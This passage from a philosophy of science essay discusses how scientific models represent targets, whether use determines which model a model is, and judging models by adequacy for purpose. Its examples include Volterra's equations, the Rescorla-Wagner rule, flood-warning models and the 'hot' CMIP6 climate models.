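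Suárez offers only necessary conditions for representation and doesn't try to say what it consists in. In his 2024 formulation, *A* represents *B* only if *A*'s "representational force" is *B* and *A* has "specific inferential capacities towards *B*". The first condition means roughly that people use *A* to point to *B*, in line with the practices of their community. The second means that a competent person can use *A* to draw conclusions about *B*, though those conclusions may be false. Suárez doesn't require *B* to exist, so on his account the wind-tunnel model could represent the Akashi Kaikyo Bridge before it was built, and nineteenth-century physicists could represent the ether.

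The drawback of Suárez's account is that it doesn't explain how people get from the model to their conclusions. The philosopher Gabriele Contessa finds this mysterious. Suárez replies that there is nothing deeper to explain, just as some philosophers hold that there is no deep theory of truth. On their view, to call "the dog is on the bed" true is only to say that the dog is on the bed. Frigg and Nguyen answer that truth corresponds to accurate representation, not to representation in general, and that even if nothing more can be said about models in general, we can still ask how a particular one works. There is clearly more to say in the case of the bridge, because an engineer needs the table to get from 8 metres per second to 80.

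Khalifa, Millson and Risjord go further and try to explain representation entirely through inference. They hold that a model represents a target if and only if people can use it to draw scientifically justified conclusions that answer questions about the target. A conclusion is justified if it is relevant, if people have interpreted the model suitably and based its values on measurements, if the conclusion follows from the model, and if nothing else undermines it. These conditions directly address the problem of contrived keys. But Sartori (2026), in *Smugglers of reference*, argues that such an account can't avoid relying on denotation. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the right bridge, or interpret a beam as its deck, without referring to the bridge.

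An artifactualist can accept much of this. Zamora Bonilla combines Knuuttila's account of what models are with Suárez's account of what they do.

### A pragmatic case for keeping the target

In *Pragmatism, Fictionalism, and Scientific Model Building*, Gentile and Lucero (2025) think part of the dispute arises because critics use "representationalism" in two ways. Some use it only for the view that representation is a relation between two objects, the model and its target, with little or no role for users. Others also apply it to philosophers like Giere and Suárez, who give users a large role but still start from a model and a target. Gentile and Lucero would keep the label for the first view, and they argue that supporters of the pragmatic view have no reason to reject accounts like Giere's and Suárez's.

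One argument for treating models as representations is that pragmatists welcome any method that works, and relating a model to a target has often worked. This is true, but it shows only that relating models to targets is one permissible method among others. A radical could also reply that the method works for reasons that have nothing to do with representation.

Gentile and Lucero's argument about testing is better. Isaac says that having a prediction to test is what matters in the laboratory, and that scientists find out afterwards whether it is correct. Gentile and Lucero reply that to find out, scientists must match the model with a real phenomenon. They propose that scientists first set the target aside and examine the model as an artifact in its own right, then return to the target to see whether the model has served its purpose.

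This describes Volterra's predators and prey quite well, since he could work out what his equations implied without observing any fish. It doesn't fit the wind tunnel, where engineers need the bridge's mass and stiffness before they can build the model, so in engineering, at least, modelers start with a target.

### How much of the dispute is about a word

Many critics of representation attack the idea that a model mirrors its target, which Sartori, Giere and Suárez also reject. Without that idea, Sartori and Knuuttila disagree about little except where philosophers should begin. Knuuttila begins with how people make and handle models, and Sartori begins with how they get from a model to a claim about its target. The better starting point probably depends on the question. Knuuttila's is more helpful for understanding why a model has its form, and Sartori's for understanding why someone was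 justified in believing a result.

The dispute with radical artifactualists may be partly verbal. If Sanches de Oliveira agrees that users of the Phillips machine pair a valve with a tax rate, and calls this a skill where Sartori calls it interpretation, they may be describing the same thing. But the dispute isn't only verbal, because Sanches de Oliveira explicitly includes the DEKI account among the views he rejects. He and Sartori disagree about whether the skill involves making claims about the target that can be true or false.

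Designing a bridge might seem to support the radical. An apprentice could adjust the shape of a model deck until it stops twisting, enlarge everything by the rules in the table, and end up with a stable bridge without ever forming a belief about it. By Sartori's own account, the model wouldn't have represented anything.

But suppose the model implies that the deck is stable in winds up to 80 metres per second, and the finished bridge begins to twist at 60. Engineers then have to work out whether the model was too stiff, the arithmetic was wrong, or the air behaved differently in the wind tunnel. They will treat the 80-metre figure as a false claim about the bridge and look for the false assumption behind it. To defend their view, radicals would have to explain how engineers trace such a failure without treating any result from the model as true or false of the bridge. If they succeeded, representationalists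 would have to give up a good deal of their position.

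## Whether use decides which model a model is

To find out why a bridge began to twist at 60 metres per second, engineers have to know what their model implied, which depends on what they took its parts to stand for. Suppose they had taken the same strip of metal to stand for the deck of a smaller bridge, at a scale of 1:50. A wind of 8 metres per second in the tunnel would then have stood for about 57 outside, rather than 80. They would seem to have had a different model, even though nothing in the tunnel would have changed.

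Whether that is right is a question about individuation, separate from the questions of what makes an object a model and what makes a model good. Even if use makes something a model, a second use need not make a second model. A woman is an aunt only because she has a niece or nephew, but a second niece doesn't turn her into a second aunt.

### One equation, two construals

The case for individuating models by use starts from the fact that people can make very different claims with the same equation. Weisberg's *Who is a Modeler?* (2004) uses "construal", a term it credits to Peter Godfrey-Smith, for the modeller's intentions about how a model relates to the world. A construal has four parts. The assignment specifies which parts of the model correspond to which parts of the target. Chemists, for example, model the bond between two atoms as a spring, which nobody could work out from the equation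 for a spring. The scope sets which aspects of the target the model is meant to cover. Volterra's predator-prey equations have no term for crowding, so they wrongly imply that crowding makes no difference if the modeller includes it in the scope, and imply nothing about it otherwise.

The other two parts are standards, which Weisberg calls fidelity criteria. A dynamical criterion sets how close the model's output must be to the real thing, for instance within ten animals of the actual population. A representational criterion sets how closely the model's inner workings must match the causes at work in the target.

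Weisberg's main example is the puzzle about Adriatic fish. Fishing fell sharply during the First World War, and afterwards the biologist Umberto D'Ancona found that sharks and other predators had become more common relative to their prey. He asked Volterra, his father-in-law, why. In Volterra's model, the average populations over a full cycle are the same as the populations at the balance point, γ/δ for the prey and α/β for the predators. The average number of predators for each prey animal is therefore

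αδ/(βγ).

Fishing lowers this ratio because it lowers α, the growth rate of the prey, and raises γ, the death rate of the predators. If both rates are 1 without fishing, and fishing kills 0.2 of each population per unit of time, the ratio falls to 0.8/1.2, or two-thirds of what it was. When the fishing stops, the predators recover.

The same algebra applies to a farmer who sprays aphids with an insecticide that also kills the wasps that eat them. With the same figures, the average number of aphids, γ/δ, rises by 20 per cent. But the farmer and Volterra can be wrong for different reasons. The statistician Egon Pearson objected that D'Ancona had not allowed for changes in fishing techniques. If Pearson was right, Volterra had less evidence for his explanation of the Adriatic, but this would not affect the farmer's use of the model. If the aphids declined after spraying, the farmer would need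 a new model, but Volterra could keep his.

Even two people interested in the same animals can need different things from a model. Weisberg imagines a biologist who advises a health department during an epidemic spread by rats and has to predict precisely how many rats a poison will kill. Equations that gave the right direction of change but the wrong numbers would be useless to that biologist, though they might be adequate for a theorist who wants to know what holds for as many predators and prey as possible.

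Someone could conclude that these are different models. People in Leeds and Lima who say "it is raining here" use the same sentence to make different statements, and one can be right while the other is wrong. Andrews (2021) counts models this way in *The math is not the territory*. Alfred Lotka had used the equations for chemical reactions, and Andrews treats Lotka's model and Volterra's as two models with one structure. Lotka and Volterra also worked quite differently, as Knuuttila and Loettgers show in *Modelling as Indirect Representation?* (2017).

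Weisberg doesn't draw this conclusion. He writes of "different modelers employing the same model" with different intentions, so in his view one model can have several construals. The weather comparison fits his view equally well, because it still involves only one sentence. Everyone can agree that the farmer and Volterra make different claims, but this means they use two models only if a model includes the claims people make with it, which is the disputed point.

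### The same rule in telephones and rats

It helps to have an example in which the uses are further apart. In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published a rule for machines that learn from their errors. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a theory of how animals learn that one event predicts another. Both used essentially the same rule:

change in strength = rate × (outcome − prediction).

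Braun (2020) explains in *Lecture 9* that the prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and that only the strengths of those cues change.

Engineers use the Widrow-Hoff rule in adaptive filters, for instance to remove the echo from a telephone line. The filter predicts the echo by adding up the caller's speech from the last few moments, with a separate weight for each moment. It subtracts this prediction from the sound on the line and treats what remains as the error. It adjusts each weight in proportion to the error and to the strength of the input at that moment. After many small adjustments, the filter removes most of the echo.

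Psychologists use the Rescorla-Wagner model for experiments on conditioning. *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (Sutton and Barto, 1987) gives an example in which a person hears a bell and then feels a puff of air in the eye, which makes them blink. After several repetitions, they blink at the bell alone. According to the model, the bell gains strength as a predictor of the puff, quickly at first, while the puff is still a surprise, and then more slowly.

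Suppose the rate is 0.2 and the outcome is 1 whenever the puff arrives. The bell, cue A, starts at 0 and rises to 0.2 on the first trial. On the second trial the error is only 0.8, so the bell gains 0.16 and reaches 0.36. Each trial removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after *n* trials the strength is

1 − 0.8^*n*.

After 20 trials this is about 0.99. The experimenter then adds a light, cue B, and presents it with the bell before each puff. The bell already predicts the puff almost perfectly, so the error is about 0.012 and the light gains only 0.2 × 0.012, or about 0.002. If neither cue had been used before, the error would have been 1 and the light would have gained 0.2, nearly ninety times as much. However long training continues, the light never gets much above 0.006 with pretraining, while without it both cues approach 0.5.

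Psychologists call this effect blocking, and Leon Kamin had found it in rats in the 1960s. It is a good test of the Rescorla-Wagner model because a simpler theory predicts a different result. If animals learned about any cue that regularly comes before the outcome, they should learn about the light as well with pretraining as without it. Had rats done so, psychologists would have had a strong reason to reject the model, but telephone engineers would have had no reason to change their filters. The same arithmetic gives very little weight to a new filter input that duplicates an old one, but engineers judge the filter only by whether it removes the echo.

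The filter can fail by overcorrecting. Suppose it has twenty inputs, all at full strength, and a rate of 0.2. Each of the twenty weights then changes by a fifth of the error, so the prediction changes by four times the error. This leaves an error three times as large in the opposite direction, and the next correction triples it again. An engineer can fix this by choosing a lower rate, but a psychologist who has estimated a rate of 0.2 from animals' behaviour can't do that, because the rate is supposed to be a fact about the animals. The psychologist would have to find out whether animals overcorrect like this when there are twenty cues, and revise the model if they don't.

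Other failures matter only to the psychologist, because they would not make echo cancellation any worse. The model treats a whole trial as a single event, so, as Sutton and Barto point out, it makes no predictions about the interval between the bell and the puff, although the interval strongly affects learning. Animals that have stopped responding to a cue also often start again after a rest, although under the model a rest should change nothing. Miller, Barnet and Grahame (1995) review the model's failures and successes in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner Model*.

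### One model or two

If sharing an equation is enough to make two models the same, the Rescorla-Wagner model and the engineers' Widrow-Hoff rule are one model, or very nearly. Rescorla and Wagner allowed the learning rate to vary with the cue and the outcome. With a single rate, their rule is identical to the engineers' rule, according to the documentation for pyndl, a software package for simulating learning. Sutton and Barto call the two "nearly identical" and aren't surprised, because animals and engineers face similar problems of prediction. Miller and colleagues add that equivalence to the Rescorla-Wagner model had become a benchmark for connectionist models (networks of simple connected units), and that modellers often achieved it by building in the Widrow-Hoff rule.

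If what matters is the conditions under which someone would be wrong, there are two models. A third possibility is that there is one model and one piece of equipment, because the filter isn't a model at all. Its weights come to describe how a particular line echoes, so they could be a model of the line, but the rule is just a procedure for finding good weights. Nobody offers it as a description of anything in the telephone. That seems right to me for most engineering, but it means the example mainly shows that use can make a rule into a model, which is a different question from whether use decides which model it is.

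A fairer test is a case in which both uses are clearly modelling. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) reports that researchers have applied the model to how people sort things into categories, judge correlations and see colour aftereffects, among many other things. The cues and outcomes stand for different things in each case, so a poor prediction about colours need not be a problem for someone who studies rats. Yet Siegel and Allan write about a single model throughout, so psychologists evidently don't think each new target needs a new model.

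This is weak evidence against individuation by use. Names often record who thought of something, and Rescorla and Wagner arrived at their rule without borrowing it from Widrow and Hoff. If they had borrowed it, psychologists might now talk about the Widrow-Hoff model of conditioning.

### What moves from one field to another

Scientists often borrow models from other fields, which seems to count against the view that a model's use decides which model it is. In *Model Transfer in Science*, Herfeld gives the example of Volterra's equations, which researchers have used to study both the business cycle and the growth of cancer cells. Herfeld and Peruzzi (2026), in *Model Transfer as a Case of Interdisciplinary Research in Science*, note that such transfers are happening even as research becomes more specialised. If a new use always made a new model, it seems that nobody could move a model between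 fields. Something has to stay the same, because otherwise economists who borrowed the equations would have to solve them again.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys has a good answer, which is that a field can borrow a template rather than a model. A template is a general form from which people can build many models. Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, is a template because nobody can calculate anything with it until they have specified the force. A physicist can build a model of a planet by using gravity as the force, or a model of a mass on a spring by using −*kx*. Someone who thinks a model's use determines which model it is can therefore say that economists borrowed a template from ecology and built a new model with it.

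Humphreys also explains why success in one field isn't evidence in another. One template describes networks that grow one member at a time, where new members are more likely to link to members that already have many links, so a few end up with a huge number. But other processes can produce the same pattern, so a researcher who finds it in a new network still has to check that the network grew this way. Likewise, the fact that millions of telephones work isn't evidence that rats learn by correcting errors.

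Other philosophers think more than the mathematics has to carry over to a new field. Knuuttila and Loettgers studied the Ising model, a model of magnets now also used in neuroscience and social science. They argue that the equations came with a general idea of how the parts of a system interact, and that this idea was part of their appeal. Wybo Houkes and Sjoerd Zwart studied how Volterra's equations were applied to the spread of new technologies, and found that the equations kept a "thin" interpretation, such as a rough idea of the kind of mechanism they describe. Herfeld doubts that one definition of a template will fit every case. These philosophers have in effect moved the dispute from models to templates, since they disagree about how much meaning a template can lose and still be the same template.

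The transfer of models to new subjects is a problem for the view that every new use makes a new model. Economists have applied models of rational choice to crime, marriage and breastfeeding, largely without changing them. Biologists who borrowed game theory from economists, however, gradually replaced its players, strategies and payoffs with concepts of their own. Seamus Bradley and Karim Thébault call the extension of an unmodified model "imperialism" and a radical reinterpretation "migration". It is natural to say that the economists kept their model and the biologists ended up with a different one. But if every new use made a new model, the economists would have ended up with a new one too.

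### Interpretation without purpose

Sartori ties a model's identity to its interpretation. On his version of the DEKI account, a model remains the same model when people use it for different purposes, as long as its interpretation and the properties it exemplifies don't change. He notes that this is compatible with judging a model's adequacy by its intended use.

This gives a clear answer about the filter: it is a different model from the Rescorla-Wagner model, because the filter's weights don't stand for what an animal has learned. It gives a fairly good answer about the lecturer who uses the Phillips machine for Britain in the morning and the United States in the afternoon. The water stands for money in both cases. If the conversion from litres to pounds or dollars belongs to the key, the lecturer has one model with two targets. If it belongs to the interpretation, the lecturer has a new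 model in the afternoon, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a change of currency.

Sartori's view has less clear implications for rats and people. If the model's subject is associative learning, psychologists have one model with many targets, but if its subject is fear in rats, a psychologist who uses it for human judgements has a new model. Sartori allows the subject to be more or less specific, depending on why someone is classifying models. A historian of psychology might then count one model where an experimenter counts several, and neither would be wrong.

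Use also re-enters through exemplification, because Sartori says that what an object exemplifies depends partly on its users' interests. In a tutorial, the Phillips machine might exemplify only that income rises after a tax cut. For someone who uses it to calculate, it exemplifies a figure, accurate to about 4 per cent. If these are different exemplified properties, then by Sartori's own condition the machine is a different model in each case, although he wanted to allow one model to have several purposes. He could reply that it exemplifies both properties in both cases, but he would then need a way to decide what a model exemplifies without relying on what its current user wants to know.

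### Aspirin, toothpaste and stopped clocks

Philosophers of technology have had a similar debate about ordinary artifacts. Some hold that the maker's intention determines what kind of thing an artifact is. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Artefacts in Analytic Metaphysics*, object that people plainly do change what kind of thing an artifact is, which this view rules out. Drug companies first sold aspirin as a painkiller, but many people now take a small dose every day to prevent blood clots. If the original makers' intention had permanently determined what aspirin is, it could never have become a blood thinner.

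Houkes and Vermaas suggest looking at use plans instead. A use plan is a series of actions, some involving objects, that people carry out to reach a goal. To make coffee, for example, someone fills a filter with ground coffee and a pot with water. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in another, and toothpaste becomes filler when someone uses it to repair a crack in a wall. Schyfter (2009), in *The bootstrapped artefact*, gives the community an even larger role. He argues that a corkscrew has its function because of how people collectively use it, not the other way round.

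If any use could settle what a thing is, malfunction would be hard to explain. A stopped clock may work well as a paperweight, but it is still a broken clock, and we couldn't say so if only its present use counted. Houkes and Vermaas deal with this by giving some plans for use a privileged status. In their account, proper use follows a plan that a community has established, usually because recognised designers devised it. A screwdriver therefore remains a screwdriver when someone opens a tin of paint with it.

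Suppose a psychologist finds that animals start responding again after a rest, contrary to the Rescorla-Wagner model, and then claims to have been using the model only to predict blocking. That narrow scope is fine if the psychologist chose it before the experiment. But if people could turn a failed model into a different, successful one just by changing how they use it, no result would ever count against a model.

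Houkes and Vermaas compromise by holding that an object must have been made intentionally to be an artifact, but that use plans settle what kind of artifact it is. Use doesn't settle which object it is, because they also say that the painkiller and the blood thinner can be "the very same object". A tablet that is used differently changes its kind but is still the same tablet. In the same collection, Massimiliano Carrara discusses Pawel Garbacz's example of a brass paperweight thrown as a missile, which remains the same thing if judged by its shape but not if judged by its function.

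Houkes and Vermaas admit that talking in this way may require relative identity, the idea that two things can be the same X but different Ys. Most philosophers are suspicious of this idea, but we don't need it for models. An equation is different from an equation with an interpretation, so the same equation can appear in two models, just as the same word can appear in two sentences.

We saw from the hammer used as a paperweight that judging a thing by its purpose doesn't make the purpose part of its identity. But that example doesn't settle when to count equations as the same. We can follow one lump of steel from the workbench to the desk, while an equation is on thousands of pages at once, and some of the people who wrote it down had never seen the others' work. French and Vickers raise the same difficulty for theories, asking how different a presentation can be before it is no longer special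 relativity.

### How finely to count

We could count models coarsely, by the equation alone, or more finely, by the equation and parts of the construal. The table shows the results for three pairs.

| What has to match | Echo filter and conditioning in rats | Conditioning in rats and category learning in people | Two psychologists who study the same rats but accept different margins of error |
|---|---|---|---|
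| The equation | Same | Same | Same |
| The equation and what its symbols stand for | Different | Depends how broadly we define a cue | Same |
| The equation, what its symbols stand for, and the standards it has to meet | Different | Different | Different |

The coarse standard is right for mathematics. The proof that twenty inputs and a rate of 0.2 will triple the error holds whatever the inputs represent, so anyone who uses the equation can rely on it. But the standard makes it hard to say what an experiment has tested. If the filter and the Rescorla-Wagner model are one model, a failure to find blocking in rats would have refuted the model used in telephones, even though it worked there.

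The finest standard has a worse problem, because it makes some ordinary disagreements impossible. Suppose one ecologist thinks Volterra's model is good enough if it predicts the number of sharks to within ten, and another requires it to be within five. They seem to disagree about whether the model is good enough, but if their standards are part of the model, they are judging different models and don't disagree. Similarly, a realist may think animals' brains calculate the prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, while an instrumentalist only wants to predict what the animals do. They can't disagree about whether to believe the model unless they have the same model in mind.

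It would also be very hard to decide which differences in use make a different model. Houkes and Vermaas ask whether a tea bag dipped in a cup for a quick drink is a different artifact from one left to brew in a pot. They don't think there is a precise answer, and they accept that. Scientists would probably find this harder to accept if they had to decide whether every change in tolerance gave them a new model.

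The middle standard is the most useful for interpreting experiments. It explains why blocking tests the Rescorla-Wagner model and not the filter, and it still lets people argue about whether a model is good enough. Its boundaries are vague, especially about scope. A psychologist who starts varying the interval between the bell and the puff is applying the model to something new, but most psychologists would call this a new test of the old model.

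Someone who prefers Weisberg's terms can say instead that the engineer and the psychologist have one model with two construals, and that blocking tests only the psychologist's construal. I don't think much depends on this choice, provided people specify the construal when they say that a model has passed or failed. Either way, a change of purpose alone doesn't make a new model. If a lecturer uses the Rescorla-Wagner model to predict how a rat will behave, and the next day uses it with the same interpretation to teach students about blocking, it is the same model both times.

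## Judging a model by its purpose

The same model can be better for one use than for another. The Rescorla-Wagner model is good for teaching students about blocking, but not for predicting how a rat will behave after a rest.

Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020) gives the most detailed account of how to judge models by their purposes. Parker starts from a 1994 paper in which Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify a computer simulation of nature, since a good record doesn't guarantee good results in future, but that observations could partly confirm one. Parker thinks even the idea of partial confirmation is misleading. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so it makes little sense to collect evidence that the whole model is true. People who believe they have confirmed a model may also trust it on matters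 where its false assumptions cause errors. Parker would instead have modellers test the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

She uses "purpose" to mean a goal, such as predicting, explaining or teaching something. Following the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, she notes that these goals are often narrow and local, such as predicting how hurricanes develop in the Atlantic or finding the source of an unusual contaminant in one river. In the title of her 2010 article on the subject, Alexandrova calls adequacy-for-purpose "the best deal a model can get". Success at a narrow goal also proves less, since a model that helps find a contaminant in one river may not help in another.

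### Adequacy and fitness

Parker defines two kinds of adequacy. In the first, a model *M* is adequate for a purpose *P* in an instance of use if and only if using *M* in that instance achieves *P*. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate on that occasion, even if using it in the same way to study rainfall or wind would often give wrong answers.

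The second kind concerns reliability. *M* is adequate for *P* in a type of use if and only if people who use *M* in that way are very likely to achieve *P*. Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level along a coast when a hurricane is near. Its developers want forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center to be able to predict whether the water will pass hazardous levels at certain places within 48 hours. The type of use includes the forecasters, their method of making predictions, and ordinary conditions, such as a climate like today's and electricity for the computers. The model is adequate if forecasters working in this way would very likely be right. A model could be adequate in this sense even if nobody ever used it. What counts as "very likely" can depend on the stakes.

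Fitness-for-purpose is the same idea with degrees, since some goals can be partly achieved. Parker ranks the possible achievements from the least that would be acceptable, *P*min, to the most anyone wants, *P*max. A model is fitter if it is adequate for something higher in the ranking. One of her examples is a model for teaching geography to high school students in Illinois. If the smallest worthwhile gain is 5 marks on a test, a globe that almost always adds at least 5 is fit for the purpose, and a computer program that almost always adds at least 12 is fitter. But another program that adds 30 marks in half the classes and 2 in the rest is not reliably adequate even for *P*min, although its average gain is the highest of the three.

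### What a model has to suit

On this account, a model has to suit its target, user, method, circumstances and goal together, so matching the target well is not enough. For example, a very accurate set of equations can explain nothing to people who can't pick out the important parts. A delicate physical model can fail as a teaching aid because the classroom shakes.

The parts also affect one another. Parker discusses a 2014 study in which Marjolin Haasnoot and colleagues built a computer model of water in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands to screen and rank policies for preventing floods and securing fresh water until the end of this century. The model had to be accurate enough about floods, droughts and the damage they cause. It also had to be fast, because the policymakers had five years to compare many policies under many possible climates. Haasnoot and her colleagues also praised the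 model for being easy to understand and adapt, since they planned to explore the options together with the people affected.

The modellers could not wait until 2100 to see whether the model was right, so they tested one part of it on past years, checking whether it correctly put the water in some important lakes above or below the level at which serious damage begins. They also compared the model's results with those of more complex models, changed the dikes in the model, and asked whether experts and stakeholders found the resulting fall in flood damage plausible. Parker observes that they never explain why passing these tests was enough. The plausibility test is probably the weakest, because experts who share the modellers' assumptions tend to find the results plausible even if those assumptions are wrong.

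A more accurate model can be the worse one for a given purpose. Suppose a town has a flood wall 5 metres high and needs 24 hours to evacuate. When a storm is coming, the town gets the data for a forecast 48 hours before the river peaks. Model A predicts the peak to within 10 centimetres but takes 30 hours to run on the town's computer, which leaves only 18 hours to evacuate. Model B is accurate only to within 40 centimetres but takes an hour, which leaves 47 hours.

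| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 10 cm | 40 cm |
| Time to run | 30 hours | 1 hour |
| Time left to evacuate | 18 hours | 47 hours |
| Adequate for the warning? | No | Yes, with a cautious rule |

The evacuation rule matters because B's errors are larger. If the town evacuates only when B predicts a peak above 5 metres, it could miss a flood of 5.3 metres that B predicts will reach 4.9. If it evacuates whenever B predicts more than 4.6 metres, it will never miss a flood, though it will sometimes evacuate when the river peaks at 4.3. So B is adequate only with the second rule, and only if the council can accept the false alarms. Model A would become adequate if the town borrowed a computer that ran it in five hours. It is already the better choice for engineers who are planning a new wall and can wait 30 hours for an answer.

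### Right for the right reasons

A model's inner workings can matter even when we judge it by its use. Parker points out that a purpose can include a condition on how people achieve it. For example, someone may want to predict whether an event will happen and to do so by taking account of the main factors that determine it.

Suppose that in a typical storm 100 millimetres of rain falls on the hills above the invented town, and half of it runs into the river. The town's rainfall data are 25 per cent too high, so model B starts with 125 millimetres. But B also assumes that only 40 per cent runs off, so its result is 50 millimetres, which is correct. The council can rely on B for warnings as long as both errors stay the same. If the weather service corrects its rainfall data, B's result falls to 40 millimetres, and the council may fail to warn the town of the next flood.

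Anyone who wants to understand why the river floods, or to predict what will happen after the hills change, should therefore reject B despite its good record. Weisberg calls this standard a representational fidelity criterion. A psychologist could apply it to Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices, by asking whether its predictions come from anything like the processes that produced the choices.

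Compensating errors also make models harder to test. An evaluator interested only in accuracy can check B's parts one at a time and count two mistakes, but one judging B's adequacy has to know how the rest of the model uses the high rainfall figure before counting it against B. Parker calls this a kind of holism and, in a later handbook chapter (2024), lists it among the obstacles to evaluating models, along with sparse observations and models too opaque to understand.

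### The "hot" climate models

Climate scientists faced these problems on a large scale with CMIP6, the sixth round of a project in which research groups run their climate models on shared scenarios. Many of the new models had a high equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a guest post on Carbon Brief, reports that 18 per cent of them had a sensitivity above 5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had concluded from several kinds of evidence that the true figure was likely between 2.5 and 4°C. Studies also found that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and that those tested on the last ice age simulated it poorly too.

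However, Parker notes in a conference abstract, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), that these models included sophisticated representations of physical processes and did more than acceptably well on a range of other measures. Climate scientists had usually weighted every model equally, a practice known as "model democracy". For its estimates of future warming, the IPCC instead weighted the models by how well they matched past warming, and combined the results with those of a simpler model tuned to the likely range of sensitivity. Its estimates for 2100 were between 0.2 and 0.7°C lower than the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the scenario. The IPCC report's chapter on projections, *Future global climate*, uses extra evidence especially for surface temperature and sea level, but still relies mainly on the CMIP6 results for other quantities.

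The guest post suggests that other researchers can get similar estimates of warming by leaving out models that respond too strongly or too weakly to rising carbon dioxide. This removes about 40 per cent of the models, which could still help scientists study other things. The risk of drought in the American southwest, for example, is very uncertain but has little to do with a model's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Researchers can keep all the models by comparing them at the same level of warming instead of the same date. If a hot model reaches 2°C in 2040 and a cooler one in 2060, they can compare rainfall in those two years. A government can't use this method to predict when warming will reach 2°C, and the method can mislead if the speed of warming affects the result.

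Parker cites the decision to downweight models for warming, but not for some other variables, as an example of judging by purpose. But someone who cares only about accuracy could have made the same decision on the grounds that the models are inaccurate about warming and more accurate about drought. A better example is that scientists can use the same model's figures for the same variable for different purposes. The guest post recommends leaving the hot models out of estimates of the most likely warming but using them to study unlikely disasters. Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) similarly argues that the hot simulations remain valuable for asking "what if". The models' sensitivity is probably too high for either use, but that is a defect only if someone wants a best estimate.

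None of this explains why the models ran hot. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, traces much of the difference to how low clouds over the Southern Ocean respond to warming, citing work by Mark Zelinka and colleagues. A blog post titled *How to judge a model beauty contest?* accepts screening as a "band aid" but finds it worrying, because scientists then get the average temperature from statistics and use the physics only to add regional detail. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* proposes giving the hot models less weight without excluding them, but that wouldn't correct how they simulate clouds either. This may not matter much to a government that wants a temperature range, but a scientist who wants to get the right temperature for the right reasons still has to fix the simulated clouds.

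### Objections to judging by purpose

Joel Katzav thinks the standard is too hard to apply to climate models, because nobody can show that a model is adequate for predicting long-term changes to within a stated margin. He would ask instead whether a model's results are "real possibilities", roughly outcomes we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. If scientists still can't tell whether a model is adequate for anything they care about, she blames the state of their knowledge, not her account.

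Some people object that her view suits only applied science, because pure scientists may just want an accurate model. She similarly answers that accurate representation can be a purpose too. This is fair, but it makes her view less distinctive, since a philosopher who judges every model by its accuracy can now claim to be judging it by its purpose. She is then mostly asking people to say in advance what they want the model for.

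Another objection is that this view counts users' limitations against the model. Model A in the flood example is excellent, and it seems unfair to call it inadequate because the town has a slow computer. Parker answers that A is inadequate only for that use, and that the best remedy may well be a new computer. In the meantime, the council needs to know which model will work on the computer it has.

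Parker agrees that very accurate models are often desirable, but she doubts that faster computers will remove every practical limit and leave accuracy as the only thing that matters. People will still find some models too complicated to understand or awkward to use. Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard warn that in climate science, greater complexity and resolution don't guarantee a more useful model for applied work. This seems right, though it is a weaker claim than it may sound. The town in the flood example chose B because the more accurate model was slow, and it would have had no reason to choose B if both models had taken an hour.

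### When the makers are not the users

Parker has extended her view from models to data. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, discuss data models, which are cleaned or processed data, such as a global temperature record built from thousands of local ones. They reject the idea that data simply mirror the world. A "35" in a weather station's log book represents 35 millimetres of water in a rain gauge, but wind affects how much rain the gauge catches. The same number can therefore be evidence about rain or about wind, depending on what else the researcher knows. A gauge read to the nearest centimetre may be good enough for one question and useless for another. Bokulich and Parker conclude that people should judge data, like models, by whether they are adequate for particular purposes.

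Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that this can be poor guidance when the people who produce data are not those who use them. Her example is research on microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in places such as soil and the human gut. Researchers sequence the DNA in a sample and use software to work out which microbes are there. According to *Metagenomics tools employed in microbiome research, 2018-2023, per peer-reviewed publications* (2024), there is no established correct way to do this, and different programs may make different assumptions about what counts as evidence of a microbe. The dataset's compilers tried to document these differences but couldn't, because publications deal with their methods so inconsistently.

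Suppose a laboratory discards every DNA sequence that appears only once in a sample, since most of these are probably errors. The resulting table may be ideal for comparing common bacteria. Years later, somebody downloads it to look for rare bacteria and finds none. The laboratory could not have judged whether the table suited a purpose it didn't know about, and the later user can't judge either if nobody recorded the deletion. In *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025), a survey of more than 700 researchers, many reported difficulties with this sort of record.

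The division is not complete. Hug and colleagues (2025) point out that many people who produce microbiome data also use other people's. A defender of Bokulich and Parker could also say that the table was adequate for one purpose and inadequate for the other, whether or not anyone could have known it. But then the laboratory has no way to check for the adequacy that makes its data good. A laboratory that publishes data for strangers needs standards it can apply without knowing their plans, such as measuring accurately, keeping the raw sequences and recording every step. Bokulich and Parker can recommend the same things, since they stress that a dataset's history matters to anyone who reuses it. Even so, Wallis's objection shows that people sometimes have good reason to aim for general accuracy when they can't name a purpose.

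### Theories that get most things wrong

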